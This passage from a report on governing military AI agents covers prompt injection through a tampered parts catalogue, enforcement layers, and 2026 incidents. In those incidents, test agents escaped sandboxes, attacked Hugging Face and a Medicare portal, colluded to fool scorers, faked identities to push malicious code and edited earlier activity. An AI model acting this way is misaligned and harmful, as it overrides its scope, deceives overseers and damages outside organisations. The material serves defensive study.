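The spare-parts agent could work the same way. It could ask for prices freely, since asking commits nobody to buy. It could order common parts by itself, but would need approval to take the last of a depot's stock. It might never be allowed to cancel another unit's order. Actions can also become harder to reverse with time. An order is easy to cancel until the lorry leaves the depot, so a short delay before dispatch would give the officer a chance to undo a mistake without slowing the agent's other work.

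Approval can fail if a busy officer signs without checking the request. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. That is a good reason to define the approval conditions by things software can measure, such as the sum involved or the stock left, instead of telling the agent to ask about anything important. A level 4 agent may not be much safer than a level 5 agent if a single careless approval would let it do the same harm.

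Feng and colleagues also propose certificates in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Connecting the spare-parts agent to a new supplier's ordering system would therefore require a new review, even if every figure in its specification stayed the same.

### Agents as subordinates

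Some officers think commanders should direct agents as they direct soldiers, rather than specify their limits in such detail. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, wants commanders to learn what their agents can do, give them intent that fits those abilities, and build trust by watching how they perform when cut off from headquarters. Under this approach, called mission command, the commander sets the purpose and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. It suits forces that expect to lose their radio links, because an agent that needs permission for every step cannot continue once the link is down.

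Nichols's evidence comes from the agents he runs in his basement, which buy underpriced computer hardware around the clock and keep working when he is unreachable. This is fairly close to the spare-parts example, except that Nichols loses his own money if they fail. He says he learned to give agents intent by getting it wrong and refining it, but he publishes no error rate. He also bounds their risk with "scaffolding, guardrails, kill switches, and tool limits". Because the agents he commands through intent also work inside these hard limits, his experience cannot show how they would behave on intent alone.

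Mission command also makes demands on subordinates. US Army doctrine, quoted in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, requires competent people in "an environment of mutual trust and shared understanding". Hepworth and colleagues are sympathetic to mission command for machines, but they accept Bunker's 2020 assessment that mutual trust does not apply to machines. A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine does not trust the commander. Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines can follow intent and show disciplined initiative. That answer may be out of date because it predates today's language-model agents, but the point about trust does not depend on how capable the machine is.

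The analogy can also encourage soldiers to see loyalty where there is none. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant unless told otherwise. The platoon might well treat it like a faithful dog, when in fact a quirk in its training makes it favour a familiar beacon.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, object on moral grounds. They argue that a decision to use force needs a justification, and that listing the data behind a recommendation does not provide one. In their view, current AI cannot reason morally because it cannot imagine alternatives or understand the suffering of others. They use the term "insubordination by algorithm" for unforeseen actions by a system that go beyond its commander's intent. The term fits some failures, but not the empty depot, where the agent disobeyed nobody. Their claim about what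 AI cannot do is also disputable, and they report no experiment to support it.

Their concern about accountability is harder to answer, and Nichols largely concedes it. He writes that an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind, so responsibility stays with the commander who deployed it. He adds that many agents may run on copies of the same model and fail together, whereas one soldier's poor performance does not make a thousand others fail.

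Answerability also affects how much an order can safely leave out. A supply sergeant about to take a depot's last alternators has reason to telephone first, partly because he has learned how supply works and partly because he will have to explain himself afterwards. Testing can show whether an agent is competent, and training may teach it some of the customs that soldiers take for granted, but neither makes it answerable. Davidovic also argues that because the agent sets its own subgoals, software does some of the interpretation that people used to do. She concludes that this makes human judgement ineffective and the use of such agents unjustifiable for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations.

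The objection is less severe for supply work, where intent can help an agent choose sensibly among permitted actions. "Leave enough for the other brigades" is worth putting in the order, but intent should not be the only protection for the depot's stock. Nichols's proposal for year-long trials allows for this by giving each unit of agents ten human staff, including a lawyer to shape the unit's authorities and boundaries and five noncommissioned officers whose job includes turning the commander's intent into standards.

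## How are the limits enforced while the agent works?

People who deploy an agent can train or instruct it to respect a limit, and they can use other software to enforce the limit whatever the agent does. Training rewards the model for some behaviour and penalises other behaviour. Written instructions are given to the model by the scaffold at the start of a task. The model will usually keep to the $5,000 order limit if it is in the spare-parts agent's instructions. If the ordering system also rejects larger orders from the agent, the limit holds even when the model ignores it.

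Instructions are still useful for intentions that exact rules cannot express, but six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warn that agents may bypass them to reach an objective. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), one of their examples is an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies add that agents may behave differently under evaluation, so good test results are weak evidence that an agent will respect a written limit in the field. An agent can also pick up new instructions from an enemy.

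### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. Conventional computers have some protection against confusing data with instructions, because the hardware can mark part of the memory as data and prevent anything stored there from running. On such a computer, opening a letter that contains the words "delete all files" does no harm.

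A language model has no such division. It receives one sequence of tokens, which contains the developer's rules, the officer's order and every catalogue page and message the agent has read so far, and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers label the different parts and train the model to give the officer's words more weight, but the labels are tokens too, and the extra weight is only a learned tendency. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), by Dotterrer, Hauptman and two colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, concludes that a model has no principled way to tell a command from text that it only has to read. The paper describes prompt injection as the foremost unsolved problem in the security of advanced models.

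The weakness is hard to remove because agents are supposed to act on what they read. The fuel agent described earlier changed its calculation when it found a message about 4,000 litres, and it would have done the same if an enemy had written it. Published defences have generally failed against attackers who adapt to them. Dotterrer and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues overcame 12 recent defences in 2025, with success rates above 90%.

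Suppose a manufacturer can edit its own entries in the brigade's parts catalogue, and an intruder breaks into its account. The intruder adds a notice to the alternator entry that deliveries now go to a warehouse in Northfield. The spare-parts agent reads the entry and prepares an order for 16 alternators at $350 each, $5,600 in all, with Northfield as the delivery address. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would probably let the notice through, because a real manufacturer might post a very similar one. The order still has to pass the layers of protection outside the model.

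### Identity and least privilege

The ordering system first has to identify who is placing an order. If the agent uses the officer's password, which is the easy way to connect it, nobody can tell from the records which of them placed the order. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned against this practice in August, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of NIST's post.

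The five countries' agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, with a secret key that it shares with no other agent. They also recommend a register of authorised agents. Systems should refuse any agent not on it, and administrators should regularly compare it with the agents actually running. A long-lived key may end up in a settings file or a log where an intruder can find it, so NIST favours credentials that expire quickly. The spare-parts agent might get one that lasts an hour, with renewals until its 72 hours are over.

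In the example, the ordering system correctly confirms that the request comes from the brigade's spare-parts agent, acting for the supply officer, but this check does not detect the false address.

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its current task needs. The agent's credential lets it read repair records, read the catalogue and place orders. It does not let the agent read personnel files, add a supplier or cancel another unit's order. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*.

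In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent much like this one broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only when it first deploys it. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. Nothing in the logs looks wrong, because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority gets a program that has it to act on their behalf. The intruder in the catalogue is doing the same thing. Under least privilege, he can misdirect some parts but cannot make the agent pay a supplier of his own.

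The minimum access an agent needs is harder to decide when nobody can list its steps in advance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to decide it. An agent keeps stopping if it has too little access and becomes a better target if it has too much. The six agencies' advice to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed helps with both problems, but someone still has to decide when to issue them.

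### Isolation and the policy enforcement point

Isolation restricts which other computers the agent can reach. The brigade could run the agent on a machine that connects only to the repair records, the catalogue and the ordering system. If the planted line had also told the agent to send the repair records to an outside website "for warranty checks", the connection would have failed. Those records would show an enemy how many of the brigade's vehicles are out of action.

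NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommended this kind of isolation in October, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They advise routing all traffic through a monitored gateway that connects only to listed addresses. They also tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Agents at commercial developers have already escaped from environments that were meant to be isolated. However, the agent does not need to escape to send the Northfield order, because it is supposed to use the ordering system.

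The policy enforcement point is software outside the agent that checks each tool call against rules and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The agent's order reaches the software as a form, which is held while its fields for the part, quantity, price, supplier and address are compared with the brigade's rules. The check doesn't use the model's reasoning, so a persuasive argument for an exception doesn't affect the result.

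| Rule | The agent's order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between noon on Monday and noon on Thursday | Tuesday, 10:15 | Allow |
| Approved supplier | Brigade's usual depot | Allow |
| At most $50,000 a day | $21,300 including this order | Allow |
| At most $5,000 an order | $5,600 | Refer to the supply officer |
| (No rule on delivery addresses) | Northfield | Not checked |

The system has to check permissions at every call. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-service agent keeps relying on permissions checked at startup, and an attacker uses them to reach account functions that should have required a new check. The enforcement point must also be the agent's only route to the ordering system. If the agent can also place orders by email, the rules protect very little. The agent must not be able to edit the rules or widen its own access.

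The last row of the table shows a fault in the specification. The supply officer never thought to limit where parts could go, so the software had no such limit to enforce.

### Approval, logs and shutdown

The order goes to the supply officer because of its price. The six agencies insist that system designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. Their examples of such actions are system resets, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records.

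If the agent writes the request, the officer may see "16 alternators, $5,600, usual depot" and will sign it. The enforcement point should instead display the order form itself, including the address, because the agent's summary comes from the same model that was misled by the planted line. This only helps if the officer reads the form. NIST compares constant approval requests to the repeated login prompts that people learn to accept without looking. It suggests a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops the agent if it leaves that range.

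Officials disagree on how much human approval is practical. At the event where Rojas spoke, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rojas doubted that agencies with shrinking staffs could keep a person involved at every step, and preferred tight permissions and continuous monitoring. For a supply agent, Rojas's position seems more realistic, as long as the right few actions require approval. A price threshold is a poor way to choose them here, because no person would have seen the false address if the agent had ordered 14 alternators for $4,900.

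In this example the officer approves the order. On Wednesday the brigade's workshop asks where its alternators are, and the officer checks the logs. They should contain the catalogue text the agent read, the tool call, the result of each rule and the name of the person who approved the order. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, points out that a log of account names alone may not show whether an employee or an agent took an action.

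Logs are useful as evidence only if the agent cannot alter them. The six agencies recommend running agents in environments where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. In one of their examples, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies also acknowledge that agents produce very long and repetitive logs, which may make the important line hard to find.

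The officer then shuts the agent down. An administrator cancels its key, so the ordering system refuses its next call, and stops the program. Stopping the program alone would not be enough if the intruder had copied the key. Many organisations may struggle to do this quickly. In MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate lists three common gaps: slow shutdown, missing agent identities and poor visibility. Appgate is developing an automatic kill switch, so he has a commercial interest, but he admits that a false alarm could shut down something important.

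Cancelling the key does not stop the 16 alternators already on their way to Northfield, though the depot may be able to recall the lorry. The outside layers kept the loss to one order and gave the officer the means to find the cause, but they did not prevent the attack. The brigade can add a rule that parts go only to its registered addresses.

### Enforcement systems from research

Adding a rule after each attack is slow, so researchers have tried to build more general protection. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tracks where every piece of data came from. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models.

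1. A privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. A quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as catalogue pages, and extracts the values that the plan asks for. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

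With CaMeL, the spare-parts agent's plan might take the price from the catalogue and the address from the brigade's own records. The planted line would reach only the quarantined model, which has been asked for a price and cannot change the plan. Even if the plan had taken the address from the catalogue, a policy that let catalogue text supply only prices and part numbers would have stopped the Northfield order, and whoever wrote the policy would not have needed to think about addresses.

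The researchers tested CaMeL on *AgentDojo*, a test set that measures both attacks and useful work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections there with comparable task performance. Its protection also has a firmer basis than that of a trained model or a filter, because it does not depend on recognising an attack.

CaMeL does not ensure that the data is true. An injection can still change the value that the quarantined model returns, so an intruder could supply a false price (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The agent also gets somewhat less useful work done under CaMeL, though *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects this loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Part of the loss probably comes from the design. The fuel agent searched the message archive because it noticed that a stock figure was five days old. Under CaMeL,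 the plan would have had to provide for an old figure before the agent looked at the database.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the original system to groups of agents, where planted text can pass from one agent to another. *CaMeLoT* extends it with temporal logic, a way of writing rules about the sequence of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. For example, a rule might require approval before every large order.

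*Progent* (2025) is closer to the brigade's enforcement point. Its rules allow or block a tool call based on the call's contents, and can specify what happens instead when a call is blocked. According to its code, developers can wrap each tool in a check or send the agent's traffic through a proxy. Progent can also have a language model write the rules for each task. After a tool returns a result, the model decides whether the rules need updating and, if so, writes new ones.

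This saves work but brings back part of the original problem, because the model that updates the rules reads material an attacker may have written. An attacker would have to deceive the model twice, once to trigger an update and once to shape the new rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the defence still depends on the model filtering out malicious instructions. Handwritten rules avoid this weakness, but people make mistakes writing them, even with Progent's tools for checking types and finding overlapping conditions. For a supply agent with three tools, handwritten rules seem manageable.

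*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a small language for writing rules, each with an event, a condition and a response. When an agent starts a payment (the event) and the amount is above a set limit (the condition), the software might require the user's confirmation (the response). This is almost exactly the brigade's $5,000 rule. The software could instead make the agent re-examine its own action, but this is weaker because it relies on the model again. The researchers built versions for agents that run code, agents that control a physical body and self-driving vehicles, so the approach extends beyond office work.

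A rule about a single payment would still miss the ten $4,900 orders in the previous section. AgentSpec and Progent make rules easier to enforce, but the supply officer still has to think of the rules. CaMeL reduces that burden for attacks that arrive through data, but it would not have saved the depot's alternators, because no attacker was involved.

### Official guidance in 2026

The allied guidance that CISA (2026) and its partners released on 1 May is the broadest official advice on securing agents. It covers all the layers in the example, and CISA and its partners also tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The NSA, which is part of the DoD, co-wrote the guidance, but this advice is hard to reconcile with the DoD's own Agent Network, a battle management project that the department announced in January and launched in June.

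October's incident practices are narrower. They are voluntary and mainly cover training and testing, although organisations that deploy agents can use them too. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The three agencies count text planted by an attacker as an instruction, so the Northfield order would not qualify as a control incident. A unit that adopted this definition for its own reporting would need a separate category for prompt injection.

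NIST's main work on agents concerns identity. On 27 October it published ten design principles, based partly on more than 600 responses to its February draft, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. They include giving agents minimal, temporary and revocable access and keeping records that agents cannot alter. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and accepts that current standards and technology do not meet every principle.

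More detailed requirements are still to come. US federal agencies choose their security measures from a NIST catalogue, and NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents. (An executive order in September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The page, updated on 20 October, listed neither version as published.

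One binding DoD rule, an instruction in force since 8 September, requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to code that is critical to security or safety, MeriTalk reports. It applies to software development, so it would cover an agent that rewrites part of the ordering system but not one that places orders.

### Where military networks differ

The allied guidance recommends a central service that decides on each request as it arrives. It does not discuss four conditions that make the layers harder to apply: units that lose contact, separate classified networks, coalition partners' agents, and old software with crude permissions.

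A unit that has lost its link cannot receive an order to revoke an agent's key. This hardly matters for the spare-parts agent, because the ordering system is at the other end of the link and can refuse the key there. It matters more when the agent's tools are inside the cut-off unit, as they may be in the network of agents the Marine Corps is testing for such units. The unit then needs its own copy of the enforcement point and someone on site with the authority to approve actions and switch the agent off.

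Credentials that expire also help, but choosing how long they last involves a trade-off. If a key lasts 12 hours and headquarters revokes it three hours after the last renewal, an agent that has lost contact can keep using it for up to nine more hours. A two-hour key would reduce that danger, but a properly working agent that lost contact would also stop two hours after its last renewal, perhaps when the unit most needed it.

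On classified networks, an agent can also produce sensitive information by combining records that each reveal little. For example, a summary of all its vehicles' repair records shows whether a brigade can fight. Booth and colleagues ask how to set the sensitivity of material that an agent has combined, and how to check that the user may see the result. CaMeL's labels on who may read each value could prevent an agent from passing a classified figure to the wrong reader, but the labels alone do not show when harmless figures become sensitive in combination. If an agent's work spans two networks that have no direct connection, administrators also have to keep the rules, keys and logs consistent across both.

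In a coalition, another country's agent may request parts from the brigade's depot. The depot then has to trust an identity issued by a foreign ministry, and it needs to know promptly if the ministry withdraws that identity. Investigators may also need logs that the partner does not want to share. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of their first project. An ally is hardly an untrusted source, but its agent poses a similar practical problem because the depot does not control how the ally runs it.

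Old software may be the most common obstacle. Suppose the ordering system has only one kind of account, which lets a clerk place, change and cancel any unit's orders. The agent's permissions cannot then be narrower than the clerk's. The brigade can put an enforcement point in front of the old system to hold the clerk's password, keep it from the agent, and pass on only permitted requests. This works well if requests arrive as forms with separate fields, but it is much harder if the agent operates the old program by clicking on the screen, because the enforcement point has to work out what each click will do. Until somebody has built and tested such an enforcement point, it would be safer to let the agent draft the orders and have a clerk enter them.

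## What happened when AI agents went beyond their limits?

In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems belonging to several companies and a government, although nobody had told them to. The public cases come from AI developers and a government testing body. Most of the agents were taking tests of hacking skill, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The cases are still useful evidence of how limits fail, because the organisations published dates, numbers and some of the agents' written reasoning. The causes fall into four groups, and most cases involved more than one: people wrongly believing a boundary existed, agents pursuing a goal beyond its scope, agents influencing one another, and slow detection.

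### A boundary that did not exist

Anthropic tests its Claude models with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag). Anthropic told the models that everything around them was a simulation and that they had no internet access. In some exercises the machines could in fact reach the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into three real organisations, in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed.

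In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to go further. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

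The models had their safety training but ran without the monitoring and classifiers (filters that detect and block misuse) that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic says the missing safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a mismatch between what a model does and what its developers want. This fairly explains how the incidents began, since the instructions described the surroundings wrongly and set no limit on where to look for the flag. It explains less convincingly why the attacks continued. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 noted early that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers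 gave the year as 2026. Only the research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warns that three incidents in three different scenarios are not a controlled comparison.

### A goal pursued past its scope

On 18 June, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines in an internal test. The statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information. The agent got round the portal's restrictions, opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The Australian government believes the agent did not access personal information. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had opened patient records,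 according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Three other Australian agencies may also have been affected, but this is unconfirmed.

The Medicare case is the closest of the four to ordinary office work because the agent's task did not involve attacking anything. A human researcher who is refused a file would normally ask for it or do without. The limited public details make it hard to tell whether the agent had the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get.

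The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded more aggressive behaviour in late July. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on a hacking challenge in two simulated networks. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet across 10 of the runs. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, because it already had internet access.

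In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says several attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by human vigilance.

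Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model oversteps. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

AISI had not specifically told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or deceive people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. It did not mention most of the internet, much as the supply officer's rules in the previous section did not mention delivery addresses. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within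 its scope. But agents overstepped in other runs where they had everything they needed for a legitimate solution, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

Smaller breaches of scope seem to be common in this kind of test. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal, and it found that every model it examined sometimes cheated on its cyber evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

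In September, AISI published results from simulations, where an agent could overstep without affecting a real organisation. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that its victims trust and install. The agents may have suspected that they were in a simulation, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number of attacks.

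In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions while browsing or doing office work. This finding and AISI's can both be true, since AISI examined supply-chain attacks and OpenAI examined everyday tasks. OpenAI's tests are more relevant to a supply office, and AISI's to a military cyber unit. However, OpenAI is judging its own product, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

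### Agents influencing one another

The largest incident began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. In July, OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent. Both ran without the cyber classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But all the sandboxes fetched software from the same internal package store, and agents found ways to reach the internet and one another through it.

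On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a message in the store asking for help, and other agents found the message. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and some internal data. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

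The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had solved. These made up only 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags, so the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary even for cheating.

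OpenAI's report describes the attack as a search for solutions online, whereas METR concludes that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scorer. METR's explanation better fits the fact that many agents already considered their tasks impossible. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' main motive. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

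METR's transcripts show how agents drew others in. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to the rest, who often passed parts of them on. Others recruited agents that had little of their working budget left, pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruited agents' own tasks but help the group. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. In their reasoning, they recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help their "peers". METR believes the group achieved things a single agent probably could not have, though METR did not run the experiments needed to measure the difference.

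OpenAI's training had made this behaviour more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that agents cheated and probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on. Some had also learned to exchange information through improvised channels. A developer that rewards persistence therefore needs to check what its agents do when they can't complete a task by permitted means.

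METR's investigation had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period under review and could redact non-public information. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR still stands by its main findings and says it mentions every important redaction.

### Slow detection

In all four cases, days or months passed before the organisation running the agents understood what had happened.

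| Case | Agents went past the limit | Operator recognised it | Affected organisations told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8 July; main attack 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic was still trying to reach one on 30 July |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September |
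| AISI: software project and others | From 25 July | 28 July | By about 4 August |

AISI was the quickest. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But agents had been overstepping their limits since 25 July, because AISI had no system for watching the runs as they happened.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package store as a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. By 4 July, agents had made so many requests that the store crashed. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They closed the routes they knew about and let cyber tests resume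 on 7 July. The next day, agents got out through a different flaw.

The monitoring tool had worked on 27 June, so the failure was more in judgement than in detection. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board at the time, and accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

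The affected organisations did not reliably detect the incidents either. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection. But neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, and the Australian government is investigating why its systems did not detect the Medicare breach.

In that case OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 30 to report it, which it did by writing to a public mailbox for vulnerability reports. Five days later, Services Australia, which runs the portal, passed the information to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay.

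The two reports on the Hugging Face attack also differ on how far investigators can trust the agents' records. METR found falsified output in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All of it appeared to be small tests, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Both found that the agents were trying to fool automated scorers, and found little or no sign that they were trying to deceive people.

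### What the developers changed

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It removed the shared package store from the test environment and began placing high-risk code in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It is expanding its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and centralising its incident response. Anthropic said it would monitor test transcripts continuously and check its vendors' work more rigorously. It also temporarily halted some training, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

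AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time. It is adding live monitoring that can block actions, along with checks that each task has a legitimate solution. In October it reported progress on its security changes and described the remaining work.

After the attack, OpenAI tested how much its ordinary safeguards would have helped. With the instructions and software of its coding product, Codex, the tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on. If these preliminary results hold up, an agent in normal use is much safer than one being tested. However, METR did not examine the safeguards.

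### What carries over to defence

The rates in these cases cannot be applied to military agents. They depend on very hard hacking tasks, missing filters and, in Anthropic's case, how many test machines happened to be online. An agent that drafts memos on GenAI.mil has neither the task nor the tools for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

But military cyber units may have good reasons to remove the same safeguards. People who defend a network need to study malicious code, and a commercial model's filters may stop them. Axios reports that Hugging Face ran into such restrictions on American models while investigating the attack on itself, and used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. A military unit using an unfiltered model for this work would be operating under conditions closer to AISI's tests than to an ordinary office. AISI warns that capable agents in "privileged-access"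 settings may take unintended actions beyond their authorised scope.

Closed military networks put most outside targets beyond an agent's reach. But OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection either, and the agents got out through a service that every sandbox needed. Military networks also have shared services, such as servers that distribute software updates, and an agent could use one to reach another unit's systems without leaving the network. In AISI's case, a software maintainer caught the malicious code, and the public registry's security system removed Mythos 5's package. On a classified network, fewer outsiders could notice such actions, so the force would have to rely on its own monitoring.

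Exercises create a further risk for armed forces, which often train on realistic copies of their networks. If an administrator leaves a live connection in place, an agent told that it is in an exercise may attack real systems, as Anthropic's models did. Mythos 5 also wrongly convinced itself that it was in a simulation, and an agent on a real operation might make the same mistake and take risks that make sense only in training. Commanders should therefore have someone test the network connections before an exercise, rather than rely on the description in the agent's instructions.

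Impossible tasks are also common in military work, where a part may be out of stock or a file's owner may refuse access. Several agents in these cases overstepped their limits when the permitted method was unavailable or seemed to be. A specification can reduce the pressure to overstep by making "this cannot be done within the limits" an acceptable result, although AISI's runs suggest that some agents would overstep anyway.

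These cases are hard to compare with Army Cyber Command's statement that none of its agents had strayed. OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents misusing an internal system on 27 June and decided that the run could continue. A military unit that made the same decision might never record the event as an agent straying.

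## Can an agent keep within its permissions and still escape control?

Yes, an agent can misunderstand an order or carry on after a correction without making any tool call that a policy enforcement point would block. Sahoo's *The Controllability Trap* describes six such failures but reports no tests of them. The evidence therefore has to come from other work, much of it on agents that write software.

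| Failure | Sahoo's name for it | Evidence in language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an order | Interpretive divergence | Observed in coding agents |
| It accepts a correction without changing course | Correction absorption | Partly observed; clearest in simulation |
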